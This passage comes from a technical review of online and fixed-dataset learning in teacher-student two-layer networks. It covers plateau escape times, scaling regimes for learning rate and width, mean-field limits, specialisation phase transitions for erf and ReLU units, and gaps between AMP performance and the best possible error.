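To describe the activations, one can replace each input component with a + b u_r plus independent Gaussian noise of variance c − a² − b². For example, if f keeps only the sign of u_r, the replacement is 0.80 u_r plus noise of variance 0.36. The student's input is therefore, in effect, a noisy linear version of the latent coordinates.

The property requires a balance condition, which limits how strongly the student's weights can align with the columns of the matrix that generates the inputs. Like Gheissari and Jagannath's condition on the size of individual weights, this condition prevents a few terms from dominating the sum that forms an activation.

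Because the inputs are correlated, the usual overlaps are not enough to predict their own changes. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues therefore divided R into contributions from the different eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the correlations, and derived a differential equation for each contribution. With 10,000 inputs, 100 latent coordinates and two hidden units in each network, the solution matched a single training run very well. All the entries of R remained comparable until α ≈ 10. Each student unit then became correlated with one teacher unit, so specialisation does not require independent inputs.

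*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) contains an equivalence theorem and a conjecture that extends it to inputs from deep generative networks, which convert random numbers into realistic images. The conjecture assumes random teacher weights and only weak correlations between the input components. It implies that, in online learning, the activations remain Gaussian while the student trains. Experiments with a range of pre-trained generators supported the conjecture.

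Gheissari and Jagannath proved this online form, but for a different class of inputs. Their input components are independent apart from a possible shift in mean between classes, and they write that this independence is essential to their argument, so the conjecture for deep generators does not follow from their theorem. As long as the lengths of the weight vectors stay bounded, the theorem holds for a notably long time, up to εN ln N steps for some positive constant ε, and therefore for values of α that grow with ln N.

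### Specialisation from a random start

The theorems for the overlaps apply when α is fixed as N goes to infinity. Random starting overlaps vanish in this limit, and without them the solution of the equations never leaves the plateau. For random starting weights, the theorems therefore imply that the probability that the student has specialised by any fixed α tends to zero. Real students specialise because N is finite and training continues for long enough. To describe this in the limit, α has to grow with N.

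The existing error bounds stop being informative before the network escapes the plateau. A bound of the form e^(Cα)/√N is small only while α is below ln N/(2C). For K = 3 and η = 0.1, C is at least 0.32 if it comes from the Lipschitz constant, so the bound is informative up to α of about 1.5 ln N at most. The escape occurs at α of about 108 ln N to leading order. With a thousand inputs, the bound stops being informative by α ≈ 11, and the escape occurs at α ≈ 450.

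Improving the constant would not be enough. The escape time varies between runs by an amount comparable to the time constant τ/η, however large N is, so no single curve can describe all the runs. In the appropriate limit, the escape time would be random and specialisation would then follow a predictable course.

This also affects what the agreement between theory and simulations shows. In most of their runs, Veiga and colleagues built the starting weights from combinations of the teacher vectors, so the initial overlaps did not depend on N. They acknowledged that this choice is artificial and shortens the plateau, but it allows their theorem to cover these runs. For random Gaussian weights, they started the differential equations from the overlaps of the simulated student, as Goldt, Mézard and colleagues had done in the hidden manifold model. The equations then include the chance differences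 in the starting weights but not the noise from the examples. Good agreement in such a test shows that the equations work from a known start, but not that they can predict the escape time from N alone.

Ben Arous and colleagues suggest a way to prove that escape takes order n ln n steps in their matrix example. They expect that one could link the noisy equation near the fixed point to the deterministic equation far from it through a series of intermediate scales, but they did not carry out the proof. For a student with two hidden units, the same reasoning suggests, again without proof, that the earlier estimate of the escape time still holds if the starting asymmetry is replaced by a random number that also includes the noise from the early examples. A proof would also have to cover the approach to the plateau. The student approaches the symmetric fixed point exponentially, so it needs a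 time proportional to ln N to come within 1/√N of it, where the noisy equation applies.

A few results do reach times of this order. Gheissari and Jagannath have a theorem for εN ln N steps, but it concerns only the distribution of the activations, and ε may be much smaller than an escape requires. In 2022, Veiga and colleagues mentioned proofs of an additional factor of ln N in simpler models and described the extension to two-layer networks as an open problem.

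*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) contains such a proof for one small network. With two ReLU units, the student first approaches a saddle where both of its vectors lie along the line that bisects the teacher vectors. The time until they have moved a fixed distance away from this line is

(1/μ − 1) ln(1/σ) + ½ ln N,

apart from a term that stays bounded. Here σ sets the size of the random starting weights, and μ is a constant of the problem. The formula has the same two logarithms as the heuristic one that Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler published in 1996. The theorem requires σ to be small compared with 1/N, so it does not apply to starting vectors of length one. Once the student has left the saddle, the remaining descent takes a time that hardly depends on N.

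Zhou and colleagues estimate how long an overlap takes to grow from order 1/√N to order one in students whose width grows in proportion to N. They compare the estimate with simulations but do not prove it. The ½ ln N in the escape time has also not been proved for online learning with a fixed number of erf units, the case that Saad and Solla solved.

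## What happens when the learning rate and the student's width change with input dimension?

Saad and Solla let the input dimension N go to infinity while the student's width K and the learning rate stay fixed. If either K or the learning rate changes with N, the linear and quadratic terms in the equations for the overlaps no longer shrink at the same rate, and the larger term determines how training ends. Veiga and colleagues worked out the possible outcomes for students at least as wide as the teacher, whose width M stays fixed.

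### How the two terms scale

In their model each network outputs the average of its hidden units instead of the sum, so the student's output stays about the same size as K grows. With learning rate γ, the training step becomes

J_i → J_i + (γ/KN) δ_i ξ,

where the extra 1/K comes from the averaging. This is the earlier update rule with γ/K in place of η, so in the changes of the overlaps the linear terms have the prefactor γ/(KN) and the quadratic term has γ²/(K²N). Now let γ be proportional to N^(−δ) and K to N^κ. (The exponent δ has nothing to do with the correction factor δ_i.) If the constants of proportionality are equal, γ/K = N^−(κ+δ). The linear terms then scale as N^−(1+κ+δ) and the quadratic term as N^−(1+2(κ+δ)), so only the sum κ + δ determines which is larger.

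The fraction of the error that a step removes on the example it uses is proportional to γ/K. As N grows, this fraction vanishes if κ + δ is positive, and the step overshoots by more and more if κ + δ is negative.

### Four regimes

To describe training with differential equations, we must measure time in units over which the larger of the two terms adds up to a change of order one. The size of this unit depends on κ + δ.

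| κ + δ | Examples per unit of time | Terms that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | N^(1+κ+δ) | Linear | Perfect learning, even from noisy labels |
| 0 | N | Both | Error levels off at a height set by the noise |
| Between −1/2 and 0 | N^(1+2(κ+δ)) | Quadratic | R stays at its starting value |
| Below −1/2 | – | – | No deterministic equations guaranteed |

In the perfect-learning regime, training for a time τ takes τN^(1+κ+δ) examples. Label noise affects the average changes only through the quadratic term, so its effect vanishes as N grows. For finite N, the earlier balance between learning and noise gives a final error of about 0.09σ²γ/K for erf units, where σ² is the noise variance. Raising κ + δ therefore reduces the final error by the same factor as it increases the number of examples. With a thousand inputs and a fixed width, setting δ = 1/2 instead of 0 divides the error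 by 32 but requires 32 times as many examples. Veiga and colleagues recommend exponents inside this regime but close to its boundary.

They tested the prediction by fitting the final error of simulated students to a power of N. For κ = 0 and δ = 1/2, the fitted powers were −0.46, −0.49 and −0.50 at three noise levels, close to the predicted −0.5. For δ = 1/4, they were −0.20, −0.30 and −0.20, which agree less closely with the predicted −0.25. Zhou and colleagues also work in the perfect-learning regime, but their teacher widens along with the student.

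The second regime is the line κ = −δ, which contains the 1995 setting (κ = δ = 0) and wider students whose learning rate grows in proportion to their width. On this line the step size is critical in the sense of Ben Arous and colleagues. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, shows that in phase retrieval at a critical step size, the step size and the noise level determine whether small overlaps with the teacher shrink or grow near a fixed point.

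When κ + δ lies between −1/2 and 0, the quadratic term lengthens the student's vectors before the linear terms have any effect. For erf units this term is positive for every pair of hidden units, so the vectors also become more alike, in directions unrelated to the teacher. R stays at its initial value. A unit of time also contains very few examples, about six when κ = 0, δ = −3/8 and the input dimension is 1,000, which helps explain why Veiga and colleagues found strong finite-size effects in this regime.

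Below −1/2, the change in Q from a single example no longer shrinks as N grows. The random parts of the changes then need not average out, and the convergence theorem does not apply. Veiga and colleagues make no claim about this regime, but in their simulations with 100 inputs, the student got stuck at a larger error than in the other regimes.

They illustrate the first three regimes numerically with K = 8, M = 4, erf units, noise of variance 10⁻³ and κ = 0.301, which corresponds to 1000 inputs, since 1000^0.301 ≈ 8. In the perfect-learning regime, the error fell towards zero as a power law. Richert and colleagues found the same slow convergence for students with more units than the teacher under the same relative scaling of the outputs.

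### The noise-limited plateau is not the symmetric plateau

With noisy labels and κ + δ = 0, the error stalls twice. It first stalls at the symmetric plateau, which occurs even without noise. After specialisation, it stalls again at a final error caused by the noise, and it stays there unless the learning rate changes.

In the example with K = 8 and M = 4, the two plateaus have clearly different heights. With averaged outputs and a small learning rate, the symmetric plateau has an error of about 0.0018. For γ = K and noise of variance 10⁻³, the noise-limited plateau has an error of about 0.0001.

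A smaller learning rate lowers the second plateau but makes the first, symmetric plateau last for more examples. Perfect learning describes only the end of training, so a student in that regime still has to get past the symmetric plateau. The count of τN^(1+κ+δ) examples assumes that the starting overlaps do not shrink with N. Random starting weights should add a factor of order ln N.

### Very wide students as a density

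The number of overlaps grows as K², so the equations become impractical for very wide students. Mean-field theory describes such students by the density ρ(J) of their weight vectors, without keeping track of individual units. The student's output is an average over this density:

σ = ∫ g(J · ξ) ρ(J) dJ.

A single hidden unit has a negligible influence on the output when K is large. Each weight vector therefore moves with a velocity that depends only on its own position and on the density as a whole,

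V(J) = ⟨g′(J · ξ)(ζ − σ) ξ⟩,

and the density changes like that of a fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρV).

One training step advances the time t by γ/(KN). When K grows at a fixed learning rate, γ/K goes to zero, so the velocity has no quadratic term. Mean-field theory therefore belongs to the perfect-learning regime.

The density equation is useful mainly because it has led to proofs that very wide networks reach the smallest possible error, under conditions on the architecture and the starting density. But the density is defined over N dimensions, so the equation is easy to solve only when N is small. The overlap equations are easy to solve only when K is small, so neither approach is practical for networks with many inputs and many hidden units.

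### Joining the two descriptions

Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, closed this gap for teachers of fixed width. They began with the overlap equations for small γ/K, which contain only the linear terms. With Gaussian inputs and given starting overlaps, these equations do not depend on the input dimension N, so they are as valid for N = 5 as for N = 1000.

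Each student vector can be split into its components R_in along the teacher vectors and a perpendicular part J_i^⊥. The label does not depend on the input's component perpendicular to the teacher vectors. If the density is initially the same in all perpendicular directions, it stays that way throughout training. A unit's M overlaps R_in and the squared length q_i of its perpendicular part are then enough to describe its position. For two teacher units, the density then has three dimensions instead of N.

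To return to ordinary differential equations, Arnaboldi and colleagues treat the perpendicular parts of different units as if they had independent random directions. In high dimensions such directions are almost at right angles, so for two different units

Q_ik ≈ R_i1 R_k1 + … + R_iM R_kM.

The overlaps between student units therefore no longer need their own equations, which leaves K(M + 1) equations. For K = 1,000 and M = 2, the number of equations falls from 502,500 to 3,000. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time T, the error differs from that of the full equations by an amount of order e^(CT)(1/√K + 1/√N), apart from a logarithmic factor. They stress that the approximation works because of how the perpendicular parts enter the equations, and that these parts need not actually be independent.

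It should work less well on the line κ + δ = 0, where the quadratic term remains. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) studied a student whose width is proportional to N and whose output weights are also trainable. The width gives κ = 1, and the learning rate, which grows in proportion to N in the notation used here, gives δ = −1. For a given teacher activation, the corrections to different hidden units share a pattern, which the quadratic term accumulates in the perpendicular parts.

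In their simulations with a thousand inputs and a thousand ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these parts rose to about 63, compared with about 4 for independent random directions. Freezing the perpendicular directions improved generalisation, which suggests that this structure is harmful.

### Specialisation in a very wide student

Arnaboldi and colleagues plotted specialisation for a student with ten hidden units and a teacher with two. All ten student units first pointed halfway between the teacher vectors, then five turned towards each. In mean-field terms, one cluster of weight vectors divides into two. The density of weight vectors is the same whichever units join each cluster, so the K! equivalent versions of a specialised student become a single state.

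The split itself is no faster in a wider student. For M = 2, let u_i = R_i1 − R_i2 be the imbalance of student unit i. Near the symmetric fixed point, the average imbalance over all units decays, as it does in a narrow student. What remains of each unit's imbalance grows as

du_i/dt = u_i/(2τ), with τ = 15.2,

where the factor of 2 comes from averaging the teacher's two outputs. Units with positive u_i go to B_1 and the others to B_2. K does not appear in the growth rate, which agrees with Richert and colleagues' finding that the curves for different K coincide once the learning rate compensates for the width. The plateau still lasts for a time proportional to ln N when the imbalances start at order 1/√N.

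Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, reached a similar conclusion for hidden units that square their activations. Their plateau is a different one, where the student has almost no overlap with the teacher. They found numerically that the best learning rate is proportional to K. With this choice, the relative fall in the error early in the escape is

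4ε² (e^(16t/M) − 1) / (1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2)),

where ε is the typical size of the starting overlaps. The student's width changes only the prefactor, while the exponential rate depends on M. If we use the formula until the error has halved, with M = 3 and a thousand inputs, widening the student from three units to an unlimited number shortens the escape by about a tenth.

### Why the infinite-width guarantee does not help

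These results are compatible with the convergence proofs, which imply that the network eventually leaves any plateau and reaches the smallest error, but give little information about how long this takes. The proofs also require a sufficiently spread-out starting density, such as that of an infinitely wide student with random weights, which has units in every direction, including some close to each teacher vector.

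When N is large, a student of realistic width has no units that start close to a teacher vector. In three dimensions, a quarter of all random vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with a given teacher vector. In 100 dimensions the share is about one in 20 million, and in 1,000 dimensions it is about one in 10⁶⁴. If N goes to infinity before the width does, every student unit starts with no overlap, so even an infinitely wide student never specialises.

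The bounds that connect finite students to the infinite-width limit also weaken with time. An error of order e^(CT)/√K remains small until a time T = A ln N only if K is much larger than N^(2CA). The rates found earlier for three hidden units make the exponent 2CA at least about 70, so the guarantee covers only students that are too wide to train.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, obtained a better bound under additional conditions, mainly that the error curves upwards around each teacher vector and that moving one unit has little effect on the others on average. A width that grows as a power of N and T is then enough for the student to follow the infinite-width student until it has learned the task. They verified the conditions for labels that depend on a single direction, where training time grows as a power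 of N. This application does not cover specialisation, because with only one direction to learn there are no different teacher units for the student's units to align with.

Even at infinite width, the error can fall in separate stages. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that students whose output weights train faster than the first layer learn the components of the target one after another, on separate timescales. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, proved this for the constant and linear components when the label depends on one direction, and analysed how learning of the quadratic component begins. The stages correspond to components of different degree, so a plateau can occur even in a task with no teacher units to tell apart.

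## What changes when the student learns from a fixed training set?

An online student always gets fresh examples, so at a small learning rate it always leaves the plateau eventually. A student that trains repeatedly on P stored examples may not have enough of them to tell the teacher's hidden units apart. Physicists first studied this case by asking what a typical student looks like among all those that fit the examples about equally well, rather than by following the course of training. They found that its hidden units specialise only when P exceeds a critical value.

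### A temperature for the weights

In this equilibrium approach, the student's weights are drawn at random with probability proportional to exp(−βPε_t). The training error ε_t is the average of ½(σ − ζ)² over the P stored examples, and 1/β is the temperature. At high temperature, students with quite different training errors are almost equally probable, while at zero temperature only those with the smallest training error remain. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, eventually produces this distribution.

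The rarity of specialised students also matters. Almost all weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to a given teacher vector, and very few point towards it. The volume of weights with given overlaps is proportional to e^(Ns), where s = ½ ln det C is the entropy and C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Specialised students therefore become typical only when the examples favour them strongly enough.

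The calculation is simplest when β is small and P is large in proportion to 1/β. The training error then equals the generalisation error, and the probability of a set of overlaps is proportional to e^(−Nf), with the free energy

f = (βP/N) ε_g − s.

For large N, nearly all students have the overlaps that minimise f. With a single hidden unit and a student vector of length one, s is ½ ln(1 − R²). As P grows, the minimum of f moves smoothly from R = 0 towards R = 1, without any transition.

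With several hidden units, let R again be the overlap of each student unit with its own teacher unit, and S its overlap with each of the others. The difference Δ = R − S measures specialisation. For small P, the free energy has its minimum at Δ = 0. In a continuous (second-order) transition, this minimum moves gradually away from zero once P passes the critical size. In a first-order transition, a separate minimum forms at a larger Δ and becomes the lower of the two, so the typical student changes abruptly. The minimum at Δ = 0 may remain as a metastable state. A student in that state can leave only through overlaps whose probability is exponentially small in N, so in a large network it stays there in practice.

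### Two hidden units and three

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr did this calculation for erf units with K = M in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998). They divided both outputs by √K and fixed the student vectors at length one, like the teacher's. They admitted that fixing the length gives the student considerable prior knowledge. The table lists the values of βP/(NK) at which the student's behaviour changes.

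| | K = 2 | K = 5 | Large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised minimum appears | 23.7 | 44.3 | 61.0 |
| It becomes the lowest | 23.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| The minimum at Δ = 0 disappears | 23.7 | 62.8 | 4πK |

For K = 2 the transition is continuous, and Δ grows as the square root of the distance from the critical point. For K of three or more it is first-order. Biehl and colleagues trace the difference to symmetry. When K = 2, exchanging the two student units swaps R and S, so the free energy can contain only even powers of Δ. With three units, one overlap in each row differs from the other two, so no relabelling exchanges R and S. The free energy can then contain a Δ³ term, which can create a second minimum while the first is still stable.

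For large K, the student learns the sum of the teacher vectors before the transition. This takes only of the order of N/β examples instead of NK/β, because the sum is a single direction, and it reduces the error from 1/3 to 0.015. At the transition, the equations give a jump in Δ from 0 to about 0.76, and the error falls from 0.015 to 0.009.

Far beyond the transition, the error falls as NK/(2βP). Near the perfect student, the training error is quadratic in about NK independent weights, and thermal noise adds ½ to βPε_t for each. The activation function does not affect this count. The paper gives an error four times as large, which does not follow from its own equation. Biehl and colleagues point out that the error decays exponentially under online gradient descent. The equilibrium student's error falls more slowly because thermal noise keeps disturbing its weights.

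The theory was checked with Monte Carlo simulations, which change the weights at random and accept or reject each change according to the training error. The networks had only 50 inputs, and β was 0.8, well outside the small-β limit. The student with two units was unspecialised at βP/(NK) = 15 and specialised at 40. With four units, the overlaps were similar at 30 and had separated into two groups at 60. These results support the existence of the transition, although 50 inputs are too few to locate it precisely.

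### Why ReLU units specialise gradually

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation and compared erf with ReLU. They corrected one part of the earlier account of erf, finding that when the minimum at Δ = 0 disappears, a poor state with R below S replaces it and persists however many examples there are.

For ReLU, they found a continuous transition at every K. It occurs at βP/(NK) ≈ 6.1 for two hidden units, 6.2 for ten and 2π for very large K. The critical values for ReLU and erf are not directly comparable because they depend on how the activation function is scaled. The order of the transition does not depend on this scaling.

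The Hermite expansion of the activation function explains the difference. Let c_k² be the variance that the component of degree k contributes to a hidden unit's output. The average product of two units' outputs with correlation ρ is then the sum of all the terms c_k² ρ^k. For large K, the student's linear component matches the teacher's as soon as P is of order NK/β, and the free energy per hidden unit is

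f/K = (βP/(NK)) Σ_k c_k² (1 − Δ^k) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²),

where the sum starts at k = 2. Expanding it for small Δ gives

f/K = constant + [½ − (βP/(NK)) c_2²] Δ² − (βP/(NK)) c_3² Δ³ + …

The ½ comes from the entropy and keeps the student unspecialised. The terms with c_2² and c_3² come from the examples. For ReLU, c_2² = 1/(4π) and c_3 = 0, so the coefficient of Δ² changes sign at 2π. The term in Δ⁴ is positive there, and the minimum moves away from zero continuously. For erf, c_2 = 0 and c_3² = 1/(24π). The coefficient of Δ² stays positive on this scale however many examples there are, and the cubic term eventually creates a second minimum. (ReLU networks with a finite K above two retain a small cubic term because S is about 1/K instead of zero, but any jump it causes is too small to see in the published curves.)

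This also fits a later finding by Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023) that transitions are always continuous for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU is not convex, so they could reject the idea that a continuous transition requires a convex activation function. Adding even a small amount of erf made the transition discontinuous. GELU has no cubic component, because it is x/2 plus an even function, but erf does.

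As with units that square their activation, the quadratic component alone can't determine which student unit matches which teacher unit, because at this order the free energy depends only on how much of each student vector lies in the space spanned by the teacher vectors. For ReLU, the degree-four component favours matching single units. Just above the transition this effect is weak, of order Δ⁴, but it still determines the equilibrium state because N multiplies the free energy. A transition at 2π is therefore compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that specialisation in wide networks depends on components above degree two.

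The same point limits what a calculation for students and teachers of different sizes can show. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) found the high-temperature ReLU transition near 2π whether the student had half as many units as the teacher, the same number or twice as many. Their theory follows the sum of the squared overlaps R_in² for each student unit and drops higher-order terms. It shows when the student finds the teacher's space, but not how the student's units divide that space. In their theory, the transition disappears when the number of teacher units is comparable to N.

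At equilibrium, the ReLU student can specialise with R approaching either 1 or −1. In the second case, the remaining student units jointly supply the missing linear part, as in the local minima with reversed units. Oostwal and colleagues found that the two states have nearly the same error, and exactly the same for infinite K. In simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and 24 examples per weight, they started runs with a slight bias towards one state or the other, and both states persisted with similar errors. The corresponding gap for erf units was much larger, so a metastable state raises the error more in an erf network than in a ReLU network.

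### Lower temperatures

At lower temperatures a student can fit peculiarities of its training set, and the training error falls below the generalisation error. To describe a typical training set, one has to average the logarithm of Z, the constant that normalises the distribution of weights. The replica method obtains this average from the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = d⟨Zⁿ⟩/dn at n = 0.

One calculates ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for n copies of the student that share a training set, then continues the result to n = 0. The calculation requires a second measure of specialisation, δ, which is the overlap between corresponding hidden units of two copies minus the overlap between non-corresponding units. A replica-symmetric calculation assumes that every pair of copies has the same overlaps.

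Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik solved the case of many erf units in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (1999). The transition remained first-order at every temperature. At zero temperature it occurred at P = NK, where the student jumped from poor to perfect generalisation. At that point there are as many equations as unknown weights, which is enough to determine the teacher if the activation function is smooth. But the unspecialised state stayed locally stable for every value of P/(NK), so a student could remain in it even with more than enough examples to learn the teacher.

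Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik also found a second transition within the unspecialised state, at P/(NK) ≈ 6.2 for β = 100 and 139 for β = 10. Beyond it, two students trained on the same examples resemble each other unit by unit (δ is above zero), but neither resembles the teacher unit by unit (Δ is still zero). The training error rises slightly, while the generalisation error does not change. They suspected that replica symmetry might fail at this transition, as it does for hidden units that output only ±1. Barbier, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, found a similar solution for units that square their activation and called it the memorisation branch.

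The corresponding calculation for ReLU followed in March 2026, in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*. The unspecialised student has an error of 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091, whatever the temperature and the number of examples. For small Δ and δ, the free energy (with a different prefactor from before) is

f = constant + c_2 Δ² − c_3 Δ⁴ + Δ²δ − c_1 δ².

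In this formula the c's are no longer Hermite coefficients. The important one is

c_2 = 1 − (P/(NK)) · β̃/(2π), with β̃ = β / [1 + β(1/4 − 1/(2π))].

The 1 again comes from the entropy and the other term from the examples. At high temperature β̃ is close to β, but as the temperature goes to zero it levels off at about 11, so further cooling eventually stops helping. Setting c_2 to zero gives the critical size of the training set:

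P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

This is 6.85 for β = 1 and 1.83 for β = 5, and it tends to 0.57 at zero temperature.

The sign change alone does not show that the transition is continuous. For that we also need the Δ⁴ term after eliminating δ. Requiring f to be stationary in δ gives δ = Δ²/(2c_1), and substituting this leaves

f = constant + c_2 Δ² + [1/(4c_1) − c_3] Δ⁴.

At the critical point c_3 is 1/12 and 1/(4c_1) is ½[1 + β(1/4 − 1/(2π))]. The bracket is therefore at least 5/12, whatever the temperature. While c_2 is positive, the minimum is at Δ = 0. Once c_2 is negative, the minimum moves to Δ² = −c_2/(2[1/(4c_1) − c_3]), which grows from zero in proportion to the excess of P over its critical value. (One of the paper's intermediate equations has δ in place of Δ, but the results that follow are correct.)

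At exactly zero temperature, c_1 vanishes together with c_2, and this expansion fails. The full equations then have a solution with Δ = δ, which grows linearly above the critical point rather than as a square root. With 0.57 examples per weight, many students fit every example exactly, and the typical one is just starting to specialise.

The calculation assumes replica symmetry, and nobody has tested that assumption for this model. The paper examines the curvature of the free energy only for changes in Δ and δ, so it could miss an instability in which copies of the student no longer all have the same overlaps with one another. The concern is smaller at zero temperature, where, without label noise, the teacher is statistically just another student that fits all the examples. This is also why Δ and δ agree there.

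### What an efficient algorithm can find

*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) studies this favourable situation for the older committee machine, whose hidden units and output take the values ±1. The student knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution its weights are drawn from. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every possible set of weights, and the best prediction averages over all of them.

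They proved that for fixed K and large N, the replica formula gives the correct normalisation of this distribution, and this normalisation determines the smallest possible error. The proof relies on a technical assumption, which they could not prove, about the sign of a sum of derivatives. The theorem also requires a smooth output function and a little noise, but they argue that these conditions can be relaxed to include the committee machine.

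The formula describes what can be learned from the examples with unlimited computing time. To find out what is practical, Aubin and colleagues adapted approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. For large N, a small set of equations predicts AMP's progress exactly. The points where AMP can stop are the stationary points of the replica formula, so it gets stuck in a metastable state if it reaches one first.

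With two hidden units and Gaussian teacher weights, this does not happen. Specialisation sets in continuously at P ≈ 2.04N, about one example per weight, and AMP reaches the best possible error on both sides of the transition. Runs with 10,000 inputs agreed closely with the prediction.

If the teacher's weights are all ±1, a gap appears even for K = 2. About P = 1.54N examples are enough to determine the teacher exactly, but AMP specialises at 1.58N and finds the exact weights only at 1.99N.

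The gap is far larger for wide networks with Gaussian weights. A specialised solution appears at P ≈ 7.17NK and becomes the best at 7.65NK. Beyond that point the smallest possible error falls roughly as 1.25NK/P, but AMP stays on an unspecialised plateau with an error of 0.28 until P is at least of order NK². With 100 hidden units, AMP therefore fails to find the specialised solution over a roughly hundredfold range of P, ignoring constant factors.

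The gap doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails in that range. It is strong evidence of computational hardness only if AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this type, as researchers widely believe. The result for wide networks also comes from the equations for AMP rather than from running it, because running it requires integrals over as many dimensions as there are hidden units.

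### Gradient descent on stored examples

Practical training uses gradient descent rather than drawing weights at a temperature. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik argued that if an algorithm reaches all weights with the same training error equally often, its students have the same typical overlaps as equilibrium students with that training error. The critical training set size does not carry over, because it depends on how often the algorithm visits each level of training error.

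Ahr and colleagues tested this with 150 inputs, ten hidden units and 7,500 stored examples, five for each weight. Each step used a randomly chosen stored example and then restored the student vectors to their fixed length. As in online learning, the errors stalled for long periods. When they plotted the generalisation error on these plateaus against the training error, most points lay close to the two curves that the theory predicts for specialised and unspecialised students. The agreement was worse at learning rates of about 2 and above, where the student vectors were more strongly correlated than in equilibrium.

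Barbier and colleagues later extended the replica theory to general activation and loss functions, for networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They compared its predictions with Langevin dynamics started from either random weights or weights close to the teacher's. In every range of training-set sizes, at least one of the two starts reached the predicted error. It matters which one, because a student that starts near the teacher has specialised before training begins. They were surprised to find that gradient descent without noise also comes close to the predicted error, given enough examples.

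These tests concern the states in which training stalls or ends. The path to those states is harder to calculate because the student has already learned from the examples it sees again. Its activations on a repeated example therefore depend on that example's label, so the next correction depends on the label in a more complicated way.

Reusing examples can help the student. Consider a teacher with a single hidden unit, activation y and output y³ − 3y. The average of label times activation is ⟨y⁴⟩ − 3⟨y²⟩ = 3 − 3 = 0, so an online student that starts perpendicular to the teacher vector gets no average pull towards it from the label alone. The cube of the label is correlated with y, however, with an average product of 324, and a repeated step on the same examples can introduce such powers of the label. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient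 Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that for a broad class of targets, including ones that are hard to learn in a single pass, two steps on the same batch are enough to produce an overlap with the relevant directions.

The permutation symmetry still holds when the student reuses training examples. If the teacher's units are interchangeable, every function of the label has the same correlation with y_1 as with y_2. The first repeated steps therefore still pull all the student vectors towards the sum of the teacher vectors, and the student has to amplify small differences between its units before they can specialise.

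Over many passes through the training set, the student can also overfit. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used dynamical mean-field theory to follow wide networks over long training times. They found that the networks learn the target and overfit the examples on separate timescales, and that the error on new inputs can rise again late in training.

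### How much of the online plateau this explains

Biehl and colleagues called the equilibrium transitions the counterparts of the online plateaus. The two are related through a single average. The second derivative of ⟨g(x_i) g(y_n)⟩ with respect to R_in is ⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩, so for large K and high temperature the minimum at Δ = 0 becomes unstable when

(βP/(NK)) ⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩ = 1.

In online learning, the differences between hidden units grow at the rate η⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩. The curvature of the activation function thus drives specialisation both online and with a fixed training set. For erf activations and unit-length weight vectors with overlaps of 1/K, the average ⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩ is 1/(4πK), which reproduces the limit of 4πK in the table. For ReLU, the average is 1/(2π), so the limit does not grow with K.

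The metastable state of a wide erf student therefore lasts until P reaches 4πNK²/β. An online student whose learning rate falls as 1/K needs on the order of NK² ln N examples to leave its plateau. In both cases, one factor of K comes from the weak curvature at small overlaps. The other comes from the number of weights for the student with a fixed training set, and from the smaller learning rate for the online student. AMP also needs on the order of NK² examples for the older committee machine, probably because that machine's hidden units are odd functions too.

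In equilibrium, entropy opposes specialisation, and below the limit an unspecialised student can remain so for ever. In online learning with a small learning rate, no such force opposes specialisation, so even the smallest difference between the hidden units grows. A large learning rate is the closest online equivalent of temperature, and it can also make the symmetric state stable.

The unspecialised states differ too. At a small learning rate, the online erf student on its plateau has short, identical weight vectors. In equilibrium, the vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular to one another, each with only a small component along the sum of the teacher's vectors. The nonlinear parts of the hidden units' outputs add to the error, which for wide networks gives a plateau error of 1/3 − 1/π, exactly twice the online value in the same output scaling.

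Online learning has no counterpart to the training set size at which a specialised state becomes the most probable one, which is 69.1NK/β for wide erf networks. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the error, so the free energies of distant states do not affect it. Knowing whether the equilibrium transition is first-order or continuous also does little to predict how the online escape starts. Small differences between erf units grow exponentially for both K = 2 and K = 3, even though the transition is continuous for K = 2 and first-order for K = 3.

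## How many examples does specialisation need in wide networks?

A student with a thousand inputs and a thousand hidden units has a million weights but about 1.5 million overlaps, so tracking every overlap, as Saad and Solla did in 1995, no longer simplifies the problem when K and N grow in proportion. Zhou and colleagues keep Saad and Solla's equations but track only the distribution of the overlaps. They estimate that specialisation takes on the order of K³ examples for tanh units and K⁴ for ReLU units, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the learning rate is low enough to control the noise.

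### One student unit and one teacher unit

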